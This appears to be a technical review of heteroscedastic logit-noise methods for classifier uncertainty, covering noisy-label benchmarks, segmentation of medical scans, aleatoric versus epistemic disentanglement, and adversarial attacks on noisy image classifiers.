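With one noise draw per example, training minimises the average of the losses over possible draws. That average penalises noise, so it can't teach the network to add variance where labels are unreliable. On ImageNet, the plain classifier reached 76.7 per cent accuracy, HET with one draw in both training and testing reached 78.5, and HET with 10,000 draws reached 79.3. About two thirds of the gain therefore doesn't need a loss that rewards variance. Similarly, on ImageNet-21k the plain classifier had a precision of 0.461, and HET-XL had 0.476 with one draw and 0.486 with 1,000. The extra draws nearly tripled HET-XL's training time.

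Part of the gain also remains when predictions don't use the variance. In one experiment, a network trained on JFT with HET had its HET layer replaced by an ordinary output layer. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples for each of 19 new tasks, its average score was 71.3, against 70.5 for a network trained without noise. HET-XL, with one noise draw in training and none in testing, also improved a model that learns to match images with captions. The model did not train on ImageNet's labels, but its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 85.29 to 85.56 per cent, a small but statistically significant gain. Its accuracy on two other datasets did not clearly change.

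The noise probably regularises the model, making it slower to fit wrong labels. Tripling the training time on ImageNet worsened the plain classifier's negative log-likelihood from 0.98 to 1.08, but HET's only from 0.86 to 0.92.

The evidence for better uncertainty estimates is weaker. HET lowered the ECE of a smaller ResNet-50 from 0.039 to 0.033, but Fortuin and colleagues found no difference between HET and a plain network. Four HET networks averaged had an ECE of 0.015, half that of four plain networks, and their accuracy was 2 points higher. HET and ensembles seem to work well together, though the HET networks trained for twice as long.

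*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation* (2025) applies HET to satellite data, where label errors are common. It treats the noise on each logit as independent, as does the closed-form comparison in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*.

### Tests with deliberately wrong labels

Englesson and colleagues wanted stronger attenuation than HET gives, so their logistic-normal likelihood treats classification as regression towards targets in logit space. The loss pulls the mean towards the target with a strength equal to their distance divided by the variance. At the variance that minimises the loss, this strength is one divided by the distance, so a target 7 logits away pulls with strength 1/7 and one 2 logits away with 1/2. With a fixed variance of 1, the strengths would be 7 and 2, and the least plausible labels would dominate training. They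 also set a minimum variance to keep the pull from growing without limit when the mean is close to its target.

The experiments tested the method on small images with corrupted labels. Symmetric noise redraws a share of the labels at random. Asymmetric noise replaces a label with a specific other class, such as dog for cat. The experiments also used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain real human labelling mistakes, and Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) puts the share of wrong labels at about 40 per cent in Clothing1M, CIFAR-100N and the noisier version of CIFAR-10N. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. GCE, or generalised cross-entropy, is a loss that limits the influence of labels to which the network assigns low probability, and it does not model variance.

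| Labels | Cross-entropy | Kendall and Gal | HET | GCE | Logistic-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 90.7 | 90.4 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 56.6 | 58.5 | 62.9 | 84.7 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 39.4 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 64.3 | 76.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 71.9 | 72.9 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 33.6 | 34.3 | 41.5 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
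| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 37.0 | 37.4 | 45.8 | 36.8 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10N, noisier version | 59.0 | 58.9 | 63.3 | 77.5 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-100N | 42.8 | 42.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Clothing1M | 71.0 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 |

Kendall and Gal's model was never more than 2 points better than cross-entropy. HET was clearly better on CIFAR-100 but still dropped about 20 points with 40 per cent noise of either type. The logistic-normal likelihood did best by a wide margin on asymmetric noise, which a network can predict from the image. GCE did best on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent symmetric noise and on CIFAR-10N. HET had the highest average on Clothing1M, but its lead over the logistic-normal likelihood was within the variation between runs.

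These results are hard to reconcile with HET's clear gain on ImageNet. ImageNet's label errors are probably rarer and concentrated among similar classes. A network can also memorise the small CIFAR training sets, after which HET has nothing left to attenuate. Englesson and colleagues didn't test their method on ImageNet, so it may not keep its lead there.

The learned variance explains only part of the logistic-normal result. With the variance fixed at 1 for every image, the method scored 65.6 per cent on the noisier CIFAR-10N and 47.7 on CIFAR-100N, both well above cross-entropy. Learning a correlated covariance raised these to 74.3 and 50.4. On CIFAR-100N, learning variances without correlations was no better than fixing them. Like the fine-tuned HET network, the final classifier predicts with the softmax of the mean and doesn't use the variance, so the user can delete the variance head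 after training.

*Pre-train to Gain* first trains the network on the images without labels, so that the features don't depend on the wrong labels. It then trains the network normally, without a noise model.

### Several plausible outlines for one image

When the edge of a tumour is unclear on a scan, two doctors may draw different outlines, but each outline is smooth. A segmentation network with independent noise at each pixel instead produces a speckled edge, because neighbouring pixels change label separately.

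Stochastic segmentation networks (SSNs; Monteiro, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2020) put one correlated Gaussian over the logits of all the pixels. The covariance has the same low-rank plus diagonal form as in HET, with ten random numbers shared by all the pixels, so changing a single number can grow or shrink a whole region. For each draw, the loss multiplies the probabilities of all the pixel labels. It then averages these products over the draws and takes the negative logarithm.

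One label per photograph can't determine a logit variance, but here thousands of pixel labels share each draw, so the network can learn more about the variance, as with the two annotators who shared a draw in the earlier example. Monteiro and colleagues illustrate this with a line of 21 pixels, of which the middle seven are either all on or all off, with equal probability. If the model treats the pixels as independent, it can do no better than giving each of the seven a probability of one half, for a log-likelihood of 7 × log 0.5, or −4.85. If the seven pixels share their noise, the best possible log-likelihood is log 0.5, or −0.69. The trained models reached −4.87 with independent noise and −0.93 with correlated noise.

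They then used 15,096 image slices from 1,018 chest scans, in which four radiologists had marked lung nodules. The mismatch between two outlines is one minus their overlap. The diversity of the model's or the experts' outlines is the average mismatch between two of them, and for the experts it was 0.399. The main score, the generalised energy distance, is twice the average mismatch between model and expert outlines, minus the model's diversity and the experts' diversity. It is zero when the model's outlines vary exactly as the experts' do.

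| Model, trained on all four radiologists | Energy distance (lower is better) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.607 | 0.000 |
| Independent noise | 0.622 | 0.007 |
| Probabilistic U-Net | 0.252 | 0.469 |
| PHiSeg | 0.224 | 0.496 |
| SSN | 0.225 | 0.609 |

Probabilistic U-Net and PHiSeg are rival methods that feed random numbers into the network. The independent-noise model lost almost all its variance, as we'd expect, because each pixel's noise affects only that pixel's probability, and a plain network can produce the same probability without noise. Training also used only 20 draws, none of which is likely to fit thousands of independent pixels at once, so the noise seems to hurt the fit more than it does.

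The SSN matched PHiSeg on the energy distance, but its outlines varied about 50 per cent more than the radiologists' did. When it trained on one radiologist's outline per slice, its diversity was 0.399, the same as the radiologists', but its energy distance was worse, at 0.365. Matching the radiologists' diversity therefore doesn't guarantee matching their outlines. The SSN's single best outline had an overlap score of 68.5 per cent on slices with a marked nodule, against 50.6 per cent for the next best model.

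On 285 brain scans, 26 per cent of the SSN's sampled outlines were closer to the radiologist's outline than the model's average prediction was. A doctor could find a better outline among the samples, but would have to recognise it. Each scan was outlined by only one radiologist, so this result can't show whether the variation among samples matches disagreement between radiologists.

De Sousa Ribeiro, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks*, identify the small number of shared random numbers as the main weakness of SSNs. They prove that adding more gives diminishing returns in the variety of outlines, and on real scans adding more made the network collapse to a single answer. Their replacement passes independent noise through a small second network that correlates the pixels. On the lung scans, it had a lower energy distance than their own improved SSN (0.181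 against 0.212) and used fewer parameters.

They also tested it on retinal photographs in which seven ophthalmologists had outlined the optic cup, a hollow in the optic nerve. One model's energy distance on these photographs fell from 0.116 with 16 sampled outlines to 0.081 with 512, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same number of samples. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (2025) applies SSNs and ensembles to images of the Earth's surface.

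## Does the variance flag errors and unfamiliar inputs, and can it tell kinds of uncertainty apart?

A classifier keeps much of the accuracy it gains from logit noise even without the variance at test time. The variance is worth keeping then only if it helps a user decide which predictions to doubt, or why to doubt them, better than the scores an ordinary softmax provides without extra computation.

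### Nineteen methods on the same network

Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented nineteen methods and tested them on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for 50 passes through the data with each method. They tested only eighteen methods there because one had memory and stability problems at that scale. For CIFAR-10, they trained a wide ResNet from scratch. They tuned each method's settings on validation images, then ran the best settings with five random seeds.

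Three of the methods learn input-dependent logit noise: HET, HET-XL and Kendall and Gal's original model, which combines a variance head with dropout. At test time, Kendall and Gal's model runs its whole network 30 times, each time with different units switched off, and averages the softmax over draws from the variance head within each run. Because of these repeated runs, it takes 2.29 seconds to process one batch of ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.05 for HET and 0.06 for a plain network.

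Mucsányi and colleagues computed fourteen scores from each model's distribution over probability vectors. These include the entropy and the highest value of the predictive probabilities, the average entropy of the individual draws, and measures of disagreement between the draws, such as mutual information and the variance of the logits. They reported the best-performing score for each method and task. They used only the usual score for the plain network, so the comparison slightly favours the methods with a distribution.

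### Errors, abstention and calibration

HET-XL detected errors on ImageNet no better than dropout or an ensemble, both much older methods. Most methods came within 0.014 AUROC of the plain network. The exceptions Mucsányi and colleagues single out are two Dirichlet heads, which ranked their own errors considerably better, and the Mahalanobis detector, which did much worse. (The Mahalanobis detector scores an image by how far its features lie from the average features of each class.) The Dirichlet heads were also less accurate classifiers, and their advantage disappeared at similar accuracy.

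For HET-XL, the choice of score made little difference to error detection, and disagreement between its draws worked about as well as the entropy of its predictive probabilities. This is probably because the two scores rank the photographs in nearly the same order, in which case the spread of the draws adds little information beyond their average. For an ensemble of separately trained networks, disagreement was among the worst scores for detecting errors.

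The abstention results were similar. The benchmark measures the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of photographs the model answers. Every method except the Mahalanobis detector scored above 0.91, and only a few beat the plain network. The Dirichlet heads did worse here because they were less accurate. The large improvements in ECE came from last-layer Laplace and temperature scaling. Both use a validation set, and temperature scaling produces no variance.

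On ImageNet, corrupting the photographs also hardly changed the AUROC for detecting errors, even at the worst level of corruption, where accuracy fell below 25 per cent. This was true of every method except the Mahalanobis detector, so it doesn't depend on a logit variance. On CIFAR-10, error detection got worse as accuracy fell.

The methods also ranked differently on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with a rank correlation of 0.52 for error detection, 0.37 for detecting corrupted images and 0.08 for predicting human disagreement. Results on small images alone, such as ZClassifier's AUROC of 0.9994 on house numbers, are therefore a poor guide to how a method will perform on larger photographs.

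### Corrupted photographs and human disagreement

To test detection of unfamiliar images, Mucsányi and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with an equal number of corrupted ones at the second of five severity levels. The Mahalanobis detector did best, but it had been trained on corruptions of exactly that severity. Ensembles did better than it at the third level, and at the fourth and fifth it was worse than the plain network. The lowest AUROC was 0.675, from a method that estimates how common an image's features are.

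Disagreement between draws often wasn't the best score for this task, although in theory it should be, since it is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. For a Gaussian process last layer, which gives each logit a variance much as SNGP does, the average entropy of the draws did clearly better than either measure of disagreement. For dropout, disagreement did about as well as entropy at mild corruption but worse as the corruption increased. Where disagreement did better, as in the closed-form results on ImageNet described earlier, its lead over entropy was tiny. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend choosing the score by testing, as one would choose a training setting.

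They also split each method's entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part and tried both on corrupted images. The aleatoric part was almost always the better detector. That contradicts the usual advice, but corruption doesn't test epistemic uncertainty alone. Blur makes a photograph unlike the training data and also destroys detail, so a blurred photograph may be more ambiguous.

Human disagreement is the natural test for a variance head, because Kendall and Gal designed the head to measure noise in the labels. ImageNet-ReaL contains votes from several annotators for each validation photograph, and Mucsányi and colleagues used the entropy of these votes as the true aleatoric uncertainty. Almost every method's score had a rank correlation of between 0.37 and 0.46 with this entropy, and no method stood out at the top. The plain network's entropy did well enough that Mucsányi and colleagues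 recommended it as the aleatoric half of a pair of uncertainty estimates. A perfect correlation of 1 isn't possible, because the many photographs on which annotators agreed all tie at zero entropy, and nobody knows the highest achievable correlation.

### A variance head in a newer benchmark

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe a software library for uncertainty methods and use it to compare 23 of them. Their variance head is the HET design with 15 shared random numbers, 100 draws and a temperature of 0.9, the value that worked best on ImageNet in HET's own experiments. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 20 passes, trained a smaller ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-10, and averaged the results of three runs. "Near" unfamiliar images show objects that resemble the training classes, and "far" ones show things such as textures. The abstention columns give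 the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of inputs rejected, and the others give AUROCs.

| Method | ImageNet: abstention | Near | Far | CIFAR-10: abstention | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| HET | 0.918 | 0.781 | 0.778 | 0.994 | 0.871 | 0.906 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
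| Last-layer Laplace | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

HET differs from the plain network by at most 0.006 on unfamiliar images, which is within the variation between runs, but it does worse by 0.009 on ImageNet abstention, which is well outside that variation. Temperature scaling, which only divides every logit by the same number, changed the detection of unfamiliar ImageNet photographs more than the variance head did. It also made abstention worse. Because it doesn't change which class has the highest logit, that loss comes from ordering the photographs differently. Dividing by a single constant can therefore change these scores by more than most of the differences that papers report between methods.

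The ensemble was best or close to best in all six columns, but it takes ten times as much compute to run. Last-layer Laplace matched it on far ImageNet images but did worse than the plain network on CIFAR-10.

Hofman and colleagues also checked how much the choice of score matters. For methods that produce several probability vectors, they replaced the entropy in the split between total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with two alternatives, one based on the highest probability and the other on squared probabilities. The three gave nearly the same results for abstention, but entropy was best at detecting unfamiliar images for almost every method. With the highest probability, the epistemic score is exactly zero whenever every draw has the same top class, which is the case for most images. SNGP's AUROC on photographs of plants and animals fell from 0.781 with entropy to 0.506 with the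 highest probability. Its logit draws evidently differ in confidence much more often than in which class they favour.

### The variance as a map

The benchmarks mostly score the probabilities that result from the variance, but an older medical study used the variance directly. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality*, trained a network on 2,000 photographs to outline skin lesions. A second network received the photograph, the predicted outline and a map of the uncertainty at each pixel, and predicted how well the outline matched an expert's. The match is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one, and a value below 0.7 counts as a failure. DeVries and Taylor trained five models for each kind of map.

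| Map given to the second network | AUROC for spotting failures | Typical error in the predicted match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.798 | 0.198 |
| Variance from a variance head | 0.855 | 0.196 |
| Entropy with dropout | 0.881 | 0.163 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.884 | 0.168 |

The variance map helped to spot failures but hardly improved the predicted match. The softmax map, which takes no extra computation, did better on both, though its AUROC was only 0.029 higher, not much more than the variation between runs. The pictures show a clearer difference. When an outline was badly wrong, the softmax and dropout maps usually marked the wrong regions as uncertain, while the variance head usually marked only a thin band around its own predicted outline.

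One possible reason is that the training loss rewards variance at pixels where the mean logits are wrong on the training images. Small mistakes happen at the edge of a lesion on nearly every image, but a network that has fitted its training set rarely misses a whole lesion in those images. DeVries and Taylor's map also left out the mean logits. The entropy of the predictive probabilities would have combined the mean and the variance, and might have done as well as the softmax map.

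### Two recipes for separating the uncertainties

Even if a variance doesn't find more errors, it might show whether they come from the data or the model. Telling these apart takes two numbers per input, which researchers compute in two main ways. Both require several versions of the network, for example from dropout or an ensemble.

The Gaussian-logits recipe follows Kendall and Gal. Each version t predicts a mean logit μ_t and a variance σ_t² for every class. The average of the variances, E[σ_t²], is the aleatoric variance, and the variance of the means, Var[μ_t], is the epistemic variance. To score each one, the program draws logits around the average mean using only the aleatoric variance, averages their softmax probabilities and takes the entropy of the average. It then repeats this with only the epistemic variance.

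The entropy-based method uses the probability vector from each version and doesn't need a variance head. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged vector. The aleatoric part is the average of the separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two, which is the mutual information.

Two versions of a cat and dog classifier are each given two photographs. Only the difference between the two logits matters, so for each photograph, each version predicts the mean and variance of that difference. On a blurred photograph of an animal, both predict a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On a photograph of a teapot, one predicts a mean of 4 and the other a mean of −4, both with a variance of 0. The largest possible entropy for two classes is 0.693 nats.

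| | Blurred animal | Teapot |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the variances | 1 | 0 |
| Variance of the means | 0 | 16 |
| Gaussian-logits aleatoric score | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Gaussian-logits epistemic score | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Entropy-based aleatoric score | 0.693 | 0.090 |
| Entropy-based epistemic score | 0 | 0.603 |

The two variances fully separate the photographs, but converting them to entropies removes the difference. The average mean is 0 for both photographs, and any Gaussian centred on 0 gives each class an average probability of one half, so the Gaussian-logits scores are at their maximum for both.

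The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever the mean logits are close together. In the earlier example, where the mean logits are 2, 1 and 0, the epistemic score with no epistemic variance is the entropy of the plain softmax, 0.83 out of a possible 1.10. Anything that makes the average prediction less confident, including noisy labels, raises both scores.

Wimmer and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the entropy-based recipe has a limit too. Its aleatoric and epistemic scores add up to a total that can't exceed the maximum entropy. An image with the highest possible aleatoric score must therefore have an epistemic score of zero, even if it is completely unfamiliar.

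The recipe also depends on what the draws represent. For the four logit draws for the cat photograph in the first section, the total entropy is 0.913 and the average entropy of the draws is 0.618, so the recipe counts the remaining 0.295 as epistemic. But the spread in those draws came from a variance head, which is supposed to model noisy labels, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. Hofman and colleagues avoid this mislabelling by giving HET only a total and an aleatoric score and treating its epistemic uncertainty as unmodelled.

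### How the estimates respond to more data

Adding training data should lower only the epistemic estimate. Mucsányi and colleagues trained their models on 10, 50 and 100 per cent of CIFAR-10 and applied the entropy-based recipe to each. The table gives averages over the test images, where the maximum possible value is 2.30.

| Method | Aleatoric, 10% of the data | Aleatoric, all data | Epistemic, 10% of the data | Epistemic, all data |
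|---|---|---|---|---|
| HET | 0.200 | 0.088 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| HET-XL | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Kendall and Gal's model | 0.184 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.034 |
| Dropout alone | 0.209 | 0.055 | 0.103 | 0.037 |

The epistemic scores fall as they should, but the aleatoric scores also fall, by more than half. Kendall and Gal's model has nearly the same epistemic scores as dropout alone, so the variance head contributes almost nothing to them. HET's draws barely differ from one another because its logit noise hardly changes the probabilities for a typical test image. This fits the earlier argument that training stops rewarding variance once the network has fitted its labels.

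### Changing one uncertainty at a time

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea more fully with two experiments. The first changes the amount of training data from 1 to 100 per cent in seven steps. The second randomly replaces the labels of a growing share of the training examples, from none to all of them. Because the second experiment leaves the images unchanged, de Jong and colleagues expect the aleatoric estimate to rise and the epistemic estimate to stay the same.

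They ran both experiments on small pictures of clothing, a table of chemical measurements of wines, recordings from a brain-computer interface, and CIFAR-10. They produced the different versions of the network with four methods: dropout, DropConnect (which switches off individual weights), Flipout (which here puts a distribution over the weights of one layer), and an ensemble of ten networks. They repeated everything five times.

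Neither recipe behaved as it should. In the data experiment, the aleatoric estimate usually rose as the training set grew, the opposite of the direction in the table above. The length of training may explain this. De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes on the smaller subsets to avoid underfitting, and a network that goes over a few hundred images many times will memorise them and become confident. The aleatoric estimate then starts low and rises with more data. Whatever the cause, the estimate depends on something that should not affect it. With dropout and DropConnect, the Gaussian-logits recipe's epistemic estimate also failed to fall consistently as data accumulated.

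In the label experiment, the aleatoric estimate rose with both methods as the labels got noisier. With Gaussian logits, the epistemic estimate also rose, and its correlation with the loss of accuracy was above 0.725. The model would seem to a user to lack more and more knowledge, when its only problem was bad labels. The conversion to entropies would be enough to cause this rise, since noisier labels pull the mean logits together. The entropy-based epistemic estimate stayed fairly steady, correlated slightly with the loss of accuracy, and fell when all the labels were random.

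### A single number for the separation

De Jong and colleagues combine the results of the two experiments into one number, the uncertainty disentanglement error. They can't observe the true uncertainties, so they use the drop in accuracy as a stand-in for whichever uncertainty the experiment changes. They then correlate each uncertainty estimate with the drop in accuracy in each experiment. The epistemic estimate should have a correlation of 1 in the data experiment and 0 in the label experiment, and the aleatoric estimate should have the reverse. The error is the average distance of the four correlations from these targets, so 0 is perfect.

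The number needs a reference point. Suppose a model makes no attempt to separate the uncertainties and gives its total uncertainty as both estimates. If the total follows accuracy perfectly, the first two correlations are 1 as required and the other two are 1 instead of 0. The error is then (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The results are:

| Source of the several versions | Gaussian logits, CIFAR-10 | Entropy-based, CIFAR-10 | Gaussian logits, average of four datasets | Entropy-based, average of four datasets |
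|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.661 | 0.295 | 0.729 | 0.460 |
| DropConnect | 0.481 | 0.331 | 0.564 | 0.459 |
| Flipout | 0.418 | 0.312 | 0.507 | 0.363 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.659 | 0.415 | 0.590 | 0.434 |

On average, every version of the Gaussian-logits recipe did worse than simply using total uncertainty as the estimate of both kinds. The entropy-based recipe did somewhat better than that baseline. De Jong and colleagues write that the entropy-based recipe beat the Gaussian-logits recipe in all conditions, but their table has one exception out of sixteen, DropConnect on the brain recordings (0.811 against 0.638).

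Because the measure is a correlation, it ignores the size of changes. An epistemic estimate that rises from 0.010 to 0.011 in step with the label noise counts as badly as one that rises from zero to the maximum. The measure also assumes a linear relationship between uncertainty and accuracy, and the paper suggests a rank correlation where the relationship isn't linear. Finally, it compares averages over a whole test set, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the estimates are right for any single image.

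The expectation that label noise leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged is also only approximately correct. After 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, our estimate of that probability has a standard error of 0.03, compared with 0.05 for a fair coin. Noisier outcomes make the probability harder to learn, so a correct epistemic estimate would rise a little. On the logit scale the effect reverses, and the standard error falls from 0.33 for the biased coin to 0.20 for the fair one. Cleaner labels gave a larger variance in a Bayesian last layer for the same reason. A correct epistemic score may therefore change slightly with label noise, but a correlation above 0.725, together with an epistemic score that rises with any loss of confidence, points to a fault in the method.

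### Is a high correlation a failure?

The two groups disagree about the simplest evidence, the correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Mucsányi and colleagues computed this rank correlation for twelve methods on ImageNet and found values between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Splitting the uncertainty another way, based on the bias and variance of predictions, gave similar results. They conclude that the two estimates measure practically the same thing.

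De Jong and colleagues reply that two correct estimates can be strongly correlated. For example, the nocturnal species in a collection of wildlife photographs might be rare and always appear in the dark. Their photographs would be ambiguous because they are dark, and unfamiliar because there are few of them. A perfect aleatoric score and a perfect epistemic score would both rank the night photographs highest. Only changing the collection would show whether the scores measure different things. Adding thousands of night photographs should lower their epistemic score but not their aleatoric score.

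Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They agree that some correlation is unavoidable on ImageNet, because its ambiguous photographs are also the undersampled ones. To measure how much, they replaced the aleatoric estimate with the entropy of the human votes and correlated that with each method's epistemic estimate. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, far below the correlations between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates.

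This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. On ImageNet, the methods' own scores had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the human votes. If a method's epistemic estimate were an exact copy of its aleatoric estimate, it would have the same correlation with the votes, around 0.4. The measured values are what we'd expect from copies, so we can't use them to tell how strongly the true uncertainties are related. The human votes are also a noisy measure of ambiguity, which lowers any correlation with them.

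Their other evidence is better. The plain network's entropy and the Mahalanobis score each do reasonably well at their own tasks, but their rank correlation on ImageNet is only 0.15, so two useful scores don't have to be strongly correlated. (The Mahalanobis score does well partly because it was trained on the same corruptions.) They also corrupted the test images to make them less familiar, which should have lowered the correlation between the two estimates. The correlations fell only slightly on ImageNet and didn't fall on CIFAR-10.

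De Jong and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they call a high correlation a sign of a well-calibrated model. Their theorem shows that correct estimates are correlated if the true uncertainties are, but correlated estimates aren't necessarily correct, because an estimator that fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty also produces them. A correlation of 0.99 is also a problem for users even if both estimates are correct. The clinic in the earlier example wants to know which recordings to repeat and which to send to a doctor. If the two scores put the recordings in almost the same order, the second score hardly helps it choose.

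### What pretrained networks change

Another possible explanation for the ImageNet results, from De Jong and colleagues, is that the benchmark fine-tuned a pretrained network. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with an ensemble of three networks, each fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights. The epistemic estimates were tiny, probably because networks that start from the same weights make similar predictions. Both correlations that should be 0 were above 0.9, and the disentanglement error was 0.545, worse than the 0.5 from using total uncertainty for both estimates. An ensemble trained from scratch had an error of 0.332 in this comparison and 0.415 in their main one, so pretraining added 0.13 to 0.21.

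They also trained an ensemble from scratch on ImageNet and applied the entropy-based recipe. The epistemic estimate passed both tests. Its correlation with the drop in accuracy was 0.97 when they changed the amount of data and only 0.015 when they changed the labels. The aleatoric estimate followed label noise almost perfectly, but its correlation in the data experiment was 0.947 instead of the ideal 0. The overall error was 0.248, the lowest of the three recipes they tried on ImageNet, none of which uses a variance head.

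Pretraining can't fully explain the high correlations in the benchmark, though, because Mucsányi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch and found higher correlations there than on ImageNet. But pretraining does affect how far their ImageNet results apply. The less favourable result is the relevant one for the many practitioners who start from pretrained networks.

### Choosing which examples to label

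An epistemic score can be used to choose which examples to label next, because labels should help most where the model lacks knowledge. Hofman and colleagues tested this by starting with a small labelled set, letting each method pick more examples over several rounds, and averaging accuracy over the rounds. Their simplest rule used a plain network and picked the examples with the smallest gap between the top two probabilities.

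| Method and score | Synthetic table, five classes | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, random choice | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Plain network, smallest gap | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| HET | 0.842 | 0.800 |
| Dropout, epistemic score | 0.655 | 0.817 |
| Dropout, total score | 0.822 | 0.817 |
| Ensemble of ten, epistemic score | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble of ten, total score | 0.857 | 0.843 |

On the synthetic table, the epistemic scores did worse than both random choice and the total scores. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are informative. HET did worse than random choice on the table and only slightly better on CIFAR-10. On a third dataset, of handwritten letters, HET's average accuracy was 0.157, against 0.934 for random choice with a plain network. A gap that large suggests the network failed to train, perhaps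 because its noise settings came from ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10 the ensemble clearly did better, but mostly because it is a better classifier. Even with randomly chosen images, it matched the plain network that chose images by the smallest gap.

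## Does the uncertainty estimate hold up against deliberate attack?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers limit the size of the change. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, so no colour value can move by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Most attacks use the network's gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss. One-step attacks use the gradient once, and iterative attacks, which are stronger, use it many times. In a white-box test the attacker has the network's weights, and in a black-box test the attacker has only its outputs.

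Random logits could make the classifier harder to fool with such attacks. Their variance could also be high on attacked images, in which case it could be used to detect the attack. A classifier might have either property without the other.

### Does noise make a classifier harder to fool?

The best-known positive result is in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2020). Their network adds Gaussian noise with a learned covariance Σ to its last features, so each logit has variance w'Σw, as in HET-XL, but Σ is the same for every image.

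For two classes, they prove that an attack that can move the logit by at most Δ can raise the chance of an error by at most Δ/√(2πw'Σw). With Δ = 1 and a logit standard deviation of 2, that is 0.20. Their training loss therefore favors large logit variances, and weight decay keeps the variances from growing without limit. The theorem limits only the error an attack adds, so the bound is small for a classifier with enormous noise even though that classifier is already guessing.

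On CIFAR-10, the noise barely reduced accuracy on unattacked images (93.2 per cent, against 93.3 without it). Under a ten-step white-box attack at 8/255, the noisy network kept 71.4 per cent accuracy, while the network without noise kept 3.9 per cent. The attack averaged each gradient over 50 noise draws. With a single draw the attack was weaker, and the noisy network kept 75.1 per cent.

Averaging over the noise answers an objection that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) raised in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Noise can make each gradient misleading, so an attack can fail even though adversarial examples still exist. They studied nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. One of the defences resized its input at random, and kept 32.8 per cent accuracy under its designers' best attack. An attack that averaged over the randomness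 reduced this to zero, even when it had to succeed on all ten of ten tries. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of hidden gradients:

- one-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones
- black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones
- an attack with no cap on the change still fails on some images
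- random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient misses
- raising the cap doesn't help the attacker

Eustratiadis and colleagues checked for all five signs on the checklist and reported none. But their own results show the second, a black-box attack that is stronger than a white-box one. At a perturbation size of 8/255, a black-box attack cut the noisy network's accuracy to 49.0 per cent, while a white-box attack with 100 random restarts left it at 71.2 per cent. On the ordinary network the white-box attack was stronger, as expected. For that check, they had used a different black-box attack, which alters only a few pixels.

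The same group later broke much of its own defence. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, argue that noise also makes the loss jagged, so that the gradient at one image says little about its neighbours. Their attack averages over nearby images as well as over noise draws. They retrained four networks with learned noise and measured accuracy, in per cent, under 100-step attacks at 8/255:

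| Network | CIFAR-10, standard attack | CIFAR-10, smoothed attack | CIFAR-100, standard attack | CIFAR-100, smoothed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-covariance alignment | 58.6 | 37.6 | 39.0 | 10.8 |
| Parametric noise injection | 31.4 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| Learn2Perturb | 20.5 | 18.2 | 18.4 | 10.3 |
| SE-SNN | 13.9 | 12.5 | 15.9 | 5.9 |

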